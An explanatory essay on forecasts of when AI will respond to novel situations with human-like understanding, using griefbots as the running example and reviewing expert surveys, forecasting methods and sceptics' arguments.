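# When will AI respond to new situations with human-like understanding? The fifty-year view, the near-term view, and what follows for griefbots

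## The question and where it came from

On 4 August 2021 the University of California, Riverside, published *Artificial intelligence is bringing the dead back to ‘life’*, a UCR News article about griefbots, which are computer programs that imitate a dead person in conversation. Their makers work from the messages, letters and recordings that the person left, or from a description by someone who knew them. In the article, four professors discussed what griefbots could do and whether people should want them. Amit Roy-Chowdhury, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, addressed how long it would be before nobody could tell a chatbot from a real person. His answer touched on a wider disagreement about when AI will respond to new situations the way a person does.

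Roy-Chowdhury thought engineers could already make a chatbot that responds much as a particular person would, if they had plenty of that person's text or voice recordings. The difficulty is with situations that are new to the chatbot. He gave the example of changing an airline ticket, which is usually easy for a person but can be too hard for a customer service bot if the case has unusual conditions. He said many AI systems were "essentially just memorizing routines". They lacked semantic understanding, a grasp of what words and situations mean, so they could not produce replies that were both entirely new and reasonable. He expected engineers would probably solve this problem one day. He reported that some in the field thought it would take "50-plus years" and others thought it was closer, but he endorsed neither view.

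The computer scientist Vagelis Hristidis, who appears on the same page, gave no timeline but shared the low opinion of current systems. He said chatbots were still ineffective in conversations on open topics, and voice assistants failed at requests such as finding a free two-hour slot before sunset at the weekend. One reason he gave is that a single wrong word can wreck a sentence, whereas a few wrong pixels in a picture go unnoticed.

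### Three events of 2020 and 2021

Three recent events prompted the article, and they differ in how much they show about AI's ability to respond to new situations. The best known concerned the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018. Morgan Neville, the director of the documentary *Roadrunner*, had used AI to model Bourdain's voice for 45 seconds of narration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain’s voice* (2021). KQED's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life* reports three lines, which Neville meant to blend in with genuine recordings. Roy-Chowdhury warned against reading much into this, because the film-makers had recordings of Bourdain in a great variety of situations. He added that people who hear of such a feat tend to conclude that AI is better than it is. Moreover, a voice clone reads out a script and doesn't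 have to respond to anybody.

In April 2017, Microsoft applied for a patent on a chatbot that converses in the personality of a specific person, living or dead. It received the patent on 1 December 2020 but never released such a product. When the patent drew attention in January 2021, Tim O'Brien, who managed Microsoft's AI programs, wrote that he knew of no plan to build the chatbot and agreed that it was disturbing, as Snopes reported in *Did Microsoft Patent a Chatbot That Lets Users Talk to the Dead?* (2021).

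The remaining event involved a working griefbot. A man had given a chatbot program text messages from his dead girlfriend to "talk" with her again. He was very probably the man Jason Fagone had profiled in the *San Francisco Chronicle* twelve days earlier, who had used Project December, a website by the game designer Jason Rohrer. According to Alex Mitchell, who studies interactive narrative at the National University of Singapore, the site ran on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and users created a character by writing a starting paragraph and some sample replies. After Fagone's story brought a rush of new users, OpenAI cut off Rohrer's access, and he moved the site to another engine.

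### How a griefbot works, then and now

The earliest griefbots could not compose their own sentences. Futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2018 bot of his father, known as Fredbot, answered each question with a quotation from his father's papers. Eugenia Kuyda's 2016 bot of her friend Roman Mazurenko searched a database of his messages for the most fitting sentence, though her team later enabled it to compose new ones, as Scientific American recounts in *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025). Commercial chatbots worked similarly. The one in Microsoft's *Project Personality Chat for Bot Developers* used an intent classifier to sort each incoming remark into one of a list of known kinds, then chose a reply from a library or, in some cases, generated one.

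The Microsoft patent, *Creating a conversational chat bot of a specific person* (Abramson and Johnson, 2020), describes what such a design does when the person's own data contains no suitable reply. The program searches data from people who resemble that person, then data from users at large, and finally a set of stock phrases. It may also ask the user questions to fill the gap. Anyone who raised a subject the dead person had left no record of discussing would therefore get a reply drawn from other sources, in a familiar voice.

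Today's griefbots start with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Such a model can carry on almost any conversation, but not in any particular person's manner. Builders have several ways to make it imitate one person, and they often combine them.

The simplest is the prompt, text that the application sends to the model along with the user's words. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) describes the technique for a chatbot that advises people who look after someone ill. The application inserts a profile of the user's circumstances into a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, which goes to the model with every conversation. In a griefbot, the profile would describe the dead person, and it could be short. The *Scientific American* journalist who made a griefbot of his father supplied a dozen or so e-mails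 and letters and a 100-word description. The instructions can also determine whether the program speaks as the dead person or about them. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tried out both options with 16 people.

Retrieval keeps the person's documents in a store outside the model. When a message arrives, software looks for passages related to it and adds them to the prompt, so the reply can draw on the relevant letter. The software can skip this step for some messages. One version of the caregivers' chatbot added passages only for the roughly 20% of messages that met a certain threshold.

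Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The builders of the caregivers' chatbot trained it only on the assistant's side of sample conversations; in a griefbot, the dead person's own lines would take that place. A model trained this way picks up mostly manner. *InterviewSim* (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on each of 100 people, using about 1,375 questions and answers per person, and compared the result with the same model given only 100 examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning raised the score for similarity of personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the rate at which answers contradicted the facts from 13.8% to 16.6%. The researchers blame the model's small size, so a larger one might retain more. But *Individual Turing Test* (Guo and Metaxas, 2026) found a similar division using one volunteer's private messages from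 more than ten years. Fine-tuning did better at the style of everyday chat, while methods that look things up did better on opinions and preferences.

Startups now sell simulations of dead people made from e-mails, photographs and voice recordings, CBS News reported in July 2026 (*AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*). Many mourners use general chatbots instead. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China, 17 of whom had used the general chatbot Doubao. Users commonly chose which memories to give a chatbot and corrected it when a reply sounded wrong.

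Roy-Chowdhury's phrase about memorised routines describes Fredbot and the airline's customer service bot very well, but it describes Project December less well because GPT-3 composed new replies. Both kinds of program were in use in August 2021, and the man in the news was talking to the newer kind.

### What makes a situation new

Suppose that a woman makes a griefbot of her father, who died in 2019, from fifteen years of his e-mails. She puts three things to it:

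(a) She asks what the family did on a holiday in Wales in 2011, which the e-mails describe.

(b) She asks how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for her work. Her father never wrote about this, but many other people have.

(c) She explains that in the spring of 2020 she obeyed the pandemic lockdown and did not visit her father's mother, who died alone in a care home. She asks whether she did right.

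How new each of these is depends on the system's training distribution, which is the range of cases its training examples come from and how often each kind of case turns up. Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not among the examples, and it comes in weaker and stronger forms. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution of cases that users bring to the finished system. If Q is the same as P, a developer can set aside some examples at random, test the system on them, and get a fair estimate of the error rate in use. If Q contains many cases that are rare or absent in P, the estimate no longer holds, and the system may do much worse or perfectly well. Roy-Chowdhury was worried about this second situation.

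A novel situation is one that differs from the training data in ways that matter for the right response. Many differences do not matter; (a) would be no harder if the holiday had been in Cornwall. The lockdown makes (c) novel because it changes what a duty to visit one's grandmother involves, and nothing the father wrote about family visits took account of a law against them.

Griefbots complicate this because they draw on two bodies of data, the general text used to train the language model and the record of one person. The holiday is in the record. If the griefbot gets it wrong, it has either retrieved the wrong information or invented something. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) lists such invention among the risks to a dead person's reputation. The trouble with the colleague is outside the record, but the general text covers situations like it well. The grandmother's death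 is also outside the record, and whether the general text covers its circumstances depends on when that text ends. A national lockdown would have been close to unprecedented for a model whose training text stopped in 2019, but among the most discussed events of the age for one with text from 2021. The same question can therefore stop being novel simply because developers have trained a later model on later text, and a better answer alone doesn't show whether the model has become more able or was just trained on more relevant text.

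Builders also decide how much a griefbot learns about the world after the person's death. Morris and Brubaker distinguish a static griefbot, which stays as the person was at death, from an evolving one. They use the term "generative ghost" only for programs that can say something new and in character, for instance about current events that the person did not live to see. By that standard, (c) is the sort of question such a program is meant to answer.

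### Three questions in one remark

Roy-Chowdhury was asked about imitations of real people, and in a few sentences he combined questions that can have different answers. One is whether AI can respond reasonably to unfamiliar situations. Observers can test that from its behaviour, without a theory of what goes on inside the machine.

Whether the system understands the situation is a separate question. Roy-Chowdhury explained the behaviour by understanding, holding that people can improvise because they have it and programs cannot because they lack it. His view would be challenged if a program began to give new and reasonable answers across a wide range of unfamiliar cases. Either the program would have acquired semantic understanding, or understanding would turn out not to be necessary for such answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these to conclude, and they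 would still disagree even if they fully agreed about the test results.

The third question is whether the program can answer as one particular person would have, which is a matter of fidelity. A wise and kind stranger could give the daughter an excellent answer about her grandmother. The stranger would handle the situation and understand it, but still might not know what her father would have said. Fredbot uses only her father's own words, but it has nothing to offer on subjects his papers don't cover.

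A 2025 court hearing in Arizona shows the difference between these abilities fairly clearly. An AI likeness of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead more than three years before, delivered a speech forgiving the man who killed him. According to *Scientific American*, his sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the speech, and the family did not trust generative AI with the script. She wrote what she believed her brother, a more forgiving person than she was, would have said. Any accuracy in the speech therefore came from her knowledge of him.

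Guo and Metaxas offer some evidence on the same point. None of the methods they tried imitated their volunteer convincingly, but all did substantially better when the judges did not know the volunteer. A program may therefore have made good progress towards seeming human while remaining some way from passing for a particular person. A columnist at TNW (2021) went further and argued that no AI, however powerful, could say what a dead person would have thought of next. If that is right, the date at which AI reaches human-like understanding has no bearing on fidelity in cases like (c). The claim is probably too strong, since friends and relatives predict one another with some success, and Wales's speech depended on her doing so. But the columnist was right that more intelligence does not by itself supply missing facts about a person.

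### What "50-plus years" means

A forecast of "50-plus" years made in August 2021 means August 2071 or later. In October 2026, August 2071 is a little under 45 years away. Someone who said "fifty years" in 2021 and says it again in 2026 has moved the forecast five years later, to 2076.

Forecasters usually express such views as a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The event could still happen well before or after that year. A researcher who gives it a 10% chance by 2035, 25% by 2050 and 50% by 2071 holds a fifty-year view, but still sees one chance in four that it happens by the middle of the century. One common way to combine a group's forecasts is to put the individual medians in order and take the middle one. If five forecasters say 2029, 2034, 2047, 2071 and never, the group's median is 2047. The "never" makes an average impossible to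 calculate, which is one reason to prefer the median. However, the group's median doesn't show how far apart the five forecasts are.

The 2021 remark that "it will take 50-plus years" has no probability attached, so 50 years could be the point at which the speaker thinks the odds are even, or the earliest date they would take seriously. The remark also doesn't define exactly what has to happen. One researcher might be satisfied by a program that can sort out any airline ticket, and another only by one that can handle whatever a competent adult can. They could agree on every fact about AI and still give dates decades apart. Surveys of AI researchers do specify an event and a probability, though the event has varied between surveys.

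## What expert surveys have asked and found

No known survey asks experts when AI will respond to novel situations as a person would. Survey designers need an event that everyone could later agree had happened, so they mostly ask when machines will do every task, or every job, better than people. A machine that could do this would have to cope with novel situations, because workers keep running into them. The reverse does not follow, since a program might sort out an airline passenger's unusual case as sensibly as a good clerk and still be unable to wire a house. The dates in these surveys therefore make sense as outer limits. Anyone who expects machines to do all human work by 2047 should expect human-like responses to new situations by then at the latest, and possibly much earlier.

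### The nearest questions

The closest wording comes from a small poll reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In early October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. "A wide range" is a much lower bar than all intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The median respondent therefore expected AGI in three to five years. With a sample this small, chance alone could shift any of these figures by several percentage points.

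Cybernews also asked whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 52.4% said it does. Since 66% thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both opinions. A researcher who thinks present methods are inadequate may still expect someone to improve on them soon.

Larger surveys include some narrower questions about unfamiliar material. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking AI researchers in 2023 about 39 tasks. These included sorting new objects into classes, recognising an object after seeing it once, playing a randomly chosen new computer game at novice level, translating a newly discovered language, and providing telephone banking services, which is similar to Roy-Chowdhury's airline ticket example. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a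 machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Around 250 people gave estimates for each task, and in their combined forecast each of these five tasks had at least even odds of being feasible by 2033.

The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes a few tasks with later dates. Respondents expected it would be 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house, 19 before it could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. They gave 12 years for a task almost entirely about novelty, in which the machine spends time in a virtual world and then writes down the equations that govern it.

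In 2023, researchers expected machines to pass most of these limited tests of novelty within about a decade. But learning a new video game is a much narrower task than knowing what to say to a daughter about her grandmother's death, and the only forecasts available for anything that broad are about human work as a whole.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. Its main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. Since each survey repeated this definition, a change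 in the answers is unlikely to come from a change in the question. A 2019 survey by another team reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so differences in its answers could come from the wording.

In the summer of 2022, the survey had 738 respondents, all of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. (Some accounts give 2059, the figure AI Impacts first reported, before small corrections to its data processing.) In October 2023, there were 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, and the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as everyone else, so the extra venues do not explain the change. OpenAI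 had launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, and many respondents would have been using it by the second.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the analysis covered 1,580 researchers and that the date for HLMI had moved to 2042. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The 2042 figure is the latest in the series, but the respondents gave it nearly two years ago.

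### How thousands of answers become one date

These dates are calculated from curves fitted to each respondent's answers, rather than taken from a typical respondent. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the three points, in which the probability of arrival around t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches or compresses it in time. The result for person i is F_i(t), the probability that this person gives to the event happening within t years, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%.

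The researchers then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. People who expect HLMI very late, or never, also lower the average at every date. In 2023 the survey team entered "never" as 100 million years, so someone who gave that answer added practically nothing to the curve in any year of interest.

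The share of each curve beyond 2071 shows how much support the fifty-year view of 2021 has. For 2023, Grace and colleagues give two points on the HLMI curve, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The simplest gamma curve (k = 1) comes close to both if the probability that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 24 years. It gives an 11% chance of HLMI by 2027, compared with the published 10%. The 48 years from 2023 to 2071 allow two halvings, so about a quarter of the probability lies beyond 2071.

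The same method also applies to a second survey question, which asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2023 the combined answer was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If the chance that this has not yet happened halves every 93 years, there is a 10% chance of it happening by 2037, again a good match, and a 70% chance that it will not have happened by 2071. The table extends the calculation to the other surveys. Its percentages are estimates, and those for 2016 and 2024 use only the 50% date.

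| Survey | HLMI: 50% by | HLMI: share after 2071 | All occupations: 50% by | All occupations: share after 2071 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 43% | 2136 | 73% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 41% | 2164 | 79% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 25% | 2116 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 16% | 2098 | 64% |

The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because an average of many different curves tends to have a longer tail than one simple curve with the same midpoint. The "never" answers lengthen that tail further.

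Even so, the HLMI columns show a fairly clear change. The fifty-year view was close to the middle of expert opinion when Roy-Chowdhury spoke in 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had become a minority position. When asked about occupations, however, researchers as a group still put most of the probability after 2071.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

This contrast is hard to justify, because the two questions are nearly equivalent. AI Impacts calls an occupation fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could seemingly do every occupation that way too. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier. In the 2023 survey, it was 69 years later. By the halving rule, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by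 2047, but gave the automation of all occupations, which HLMI seems to guarantee, a chance of about 16% by the same year.

The gap between answers to the HLMI and occupations questions was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 56 years in the 2024 survey. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question follows questions about particular jobs. In those, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. The category they named most often was computing and mathematics, their own field. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that some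 people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines.

The effect of thinking about particular jobs is especially relevant to griefbots. The phrase "every task" is abstract and may bring to mind things computers already do well, whereas someone who pictures a surgeon also pictures an operation going wrong. If that explains part of the gap, researchers become more cautious when a question reminds them of unusual cases, the kind Roy-Chowdhury had in mind. The surveys can't confirm this, because nobody has varied only that feature of the question.

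Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for the years, and gives the other half set years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023, respondents who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance by 2057. The HLMI question asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years from the survey date, whereas most other questions used 10, 20 and 50. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that results would stay comparable. They do not know whether asking for years or probabilities is more accurate, so they combined both groups' answers with equal weight to produce the published estimate of 2047.

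A third method asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then calculated the time remaining at the same pace. Someone who had worked for five years and thought the area had covered a quarter of the distance would have fifteen years to go. The median result was 19 years. This is close to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 years for occupations, which is some reason to trust the HLMI figure more. But the method assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

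### Who answers

The response rate among invited researchers was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in 2024. Low rates are normal for long mailing lists, but they would distort the results if people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to reply. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the 2023 invitations vague about the subject and offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. They also looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to affect the results much.

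Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts and alarmists did not dominate the sample. It also means that most answers came from people who know a great deal about AI but had given the question little thought.

The choice of whom to invite may also bias the results. AI Impacts recruits from the author lists of academic venues, where the leading AI companies have been publishing less. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think that staff at those companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. If those staff expect faster progress than academics do, a survey of the whole profession would give a date earlier than 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers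 may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since optimists are more likely to enter it. That would make the date too early. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

Grace and colleagues also found that respondents in 2023 who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. A change in the mix of countries respondents come from could therefore move the combined date by a few years, even if no one changed their mind.

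### The 2026 panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts. Each month the institute puts new questions to computer scientists, economists and technologists on the panel. It also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

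The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the questions in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect that agreement, assuming it happens.

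The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees this century, a condition that press reports could easily drop by shortening the result to "experts expect AGI by 2050". The unconditional chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It is about 20% by 2039 and about 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The chance that the panel has not agreed by 2071 is somewhat less than 40%, which includes the 20% chance that it does not agree before 2100.

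These products are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. Suppose a panel has three experts. The first is certain that AGI will come this century but gives it only a 20% chance by 2050. The second gives it an 80% chance this century and, if it does come this century, a 50% chance by 2050. The third gives it only a 30% chance this century but, if it does come, a 90% chance by 2050, on the view that present methods will work soon if they work at all. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the experts' own chances for 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. Calculating the correct figure would require each panelist's pair of answers.

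The panel's unconditional date is about fifteen years later than AI Impacts' date of 2042, even though the institute left out physical work, which should make its target easier to reach. Part of the difference is probably because panelists had to predict when a majority of their colleagues would accept that AGI had arrived, and experts may keep arguing for years after it does. More than a fifth of researchers, after all, think AGI has already arrived by the Cybernews definition.

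The institute's questions about the panel's own future opinions can also confuse readers. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. A reader objected that this misreported the answers. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. That is an expected share of votes, not a probability, so an expert who felt sure that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while giving "rapid" almost no chance of being the panel's verdict. The AGI question avoids this problem because experts give the probability that a majority will agree.

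Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has produced earlier dates than either group of experts. Its users forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. They also list forecasts based on explicit models, such as models of how much computation human-level AI would need. These models also disagree, with medians ranging from 2052 to after 3000.

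### How well the forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI or AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on AGI from which to judge them. Researchers can, however, check how well the same kinds of people have forecast smaller and nearer events.

A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute opened on 20 April 2026 offers a good test of expert forecasts. It used the time horizon, a measure reported by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes at a given rate of success. The Institute asked its panel how long the best time horizon would be at the end of 2026 for software tasks with 80% success. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4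 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress that the experts had expected to take more than eight months was nearly complete in under three weeks. This is one measure over a short period, and a single strong model can produce such a jump, but the experts underestimated the pace of progress.

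The task forecasts in the 2023 survey offer weaker evidence of the same kind. Respondents gave machines an even chance of building a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems, which suggests that machines reached this milestone on time or early. The same paper describes an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. The survey's respondents had expected a machine to research and write a high-quality paper in about 2042. That date now looks too late, although the workshop paper doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because workshops usually set a lower bar than the conferences that host them.

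Researchers in 2016 apparently made the opposite error too, and were too hopeful about many particular tasks even while they put HLMI as far away as 2061. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. This is a reason to doubt today's short forecasts as well. Grace and colleagues also say that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly, and that the large effects of wording suggest even the averages are not an accurate guide.

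The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since 2016. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because their forecasts would already include any change they could foresee. Three moves are too few to prove a bias, and two were small, but they fit a pattern in which researchers underestimate progress and then only partly correct themselves. If that pattern holds, the next survey will give a date before 2042.

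Part of the shift could come from different people answering each time, but the Forecasting Research Institute has also compared answers from the same people. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 10, the maximum, means changes as great as the rise of humans. The average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Among all participants, including the public, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

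These results don't rule out a date in the 2070s. The combined forecast from 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be almost no evidence about the quality of the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. The forecasts can't be properly tested until the 2040s and later.

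## The case that it will take decades

The best-known sceptics mostly argue that present methods have a serious flaw, and rarely defend the fifty-year view. As the Cybernews poll suggested, a researcher can believe that present methods are seriously flawed and still expect AGI soon. Anyone who uses the sceptics' arguments to support a date in the 2070s also has to show that the flaw will take a long time to fix.

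### What the sceptics forecast

The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to giving a date. He entered the field in 1976 and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He labels a robot that understands the existence of people as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In the summer of 2026, he left both dates unchanged in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

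These dates are lower bounds rather than medians. Someone with a median estimate of 2055 and someone with a median of 2200 could both agree with "not before 2050".

Brooks also predicted, too hopefully, that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into recognisable patterns. ChatGPT met the second condition, but Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that long-term context would need some memory of past episodes, and probably a model that keeps updating itself.

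Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and gives no date. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build an alternative. According to FutureSearch, he has indicated that the company may have no product for about five years. That is slow for a startup, but he probably would not have founded one if he expected to wait until 2071.

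Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives no date in *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study technology's effects on society. They argue that nobody can forecast whether AI will automate a particular job, because no test reproduces the messy complexity of the world. If they are right, a forecast of 2071 is as unreliable as one of 2030.

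Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has taken a middle position. In an interview titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years off. In October 2025 he also dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, as "slop". Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he was calling them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. He had changed his mind about how useful agents were, which doesn't necessarily change his ten-year estimate. That estimate overlaps with the one Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave at Davos in January 2026, which was "five to 10 years", according to Fortune (2026).

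### Rare cases

Roy-Chowdhury's worry about the unusual airline ticket is an instance of a general argument:

1. A system that learns from examples copes with situations that resemble them and may fail badly on others.
2. The world keeps producing situations that no collection of examples includes.
3. People cope with most of these situations.
4. So a system will not respond as people do merely because it has learned from more examples.

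Mitchell gives the example of Tesla drivers who noticed that their self-driving software kept braking at the same spot, where a billboard showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. A person knows that a picture of a stop sign on a billboard is not an instruction, she told Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), but the software's training had included nothing like it. LeCun sees the same weakness in chatbots. Developers can train a model on the common questions, but there are always many rarer ones, and on those a system that appeared smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

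The rarer an event is, the more examples a developer needs to cover it. Suppose 1% of conversations with a chatbot involve events that each come up about once in a million conversations. Another 1% involve events ten times rarer, another 1% events ten times rarer than that, and so on for several more steps. A developer with a few million examples will have covered most of the once-in-a-million events. Covering the next 1% of conversations takes ten times as many examples, and the 1% after that takes a hundred times as many as the first.

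The calculation's most questionable assumption is that a system has to learn each kind of event separately. Software that had learned to ignore the pictures on any billboard would not need an example of every one. The number of examples a system needs therefore depends on how well it can apply what it learns from one case to others.

In about 2021, Mitchell discussed a program that played an Atari game superbly until someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. She said that such machines seemed unable to transfer their brilliance to any other domain. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her whether that was still true. She replied that the program had learned only one game, whereas language models have learned from so much that "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". She added that they are pretty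 good at combining material from different areas. Strogatz had just described how an AI system solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. Mitchell agreed that this was creative, and a program that merely memorised routines could hardly have done it.

Older evidence for the argument is also somewhat weaker now. Researchers at Apple took simple word problems and added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. In results from 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with these details than without them. Developers have since replaced those models, and AI systems have won gold medals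 at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

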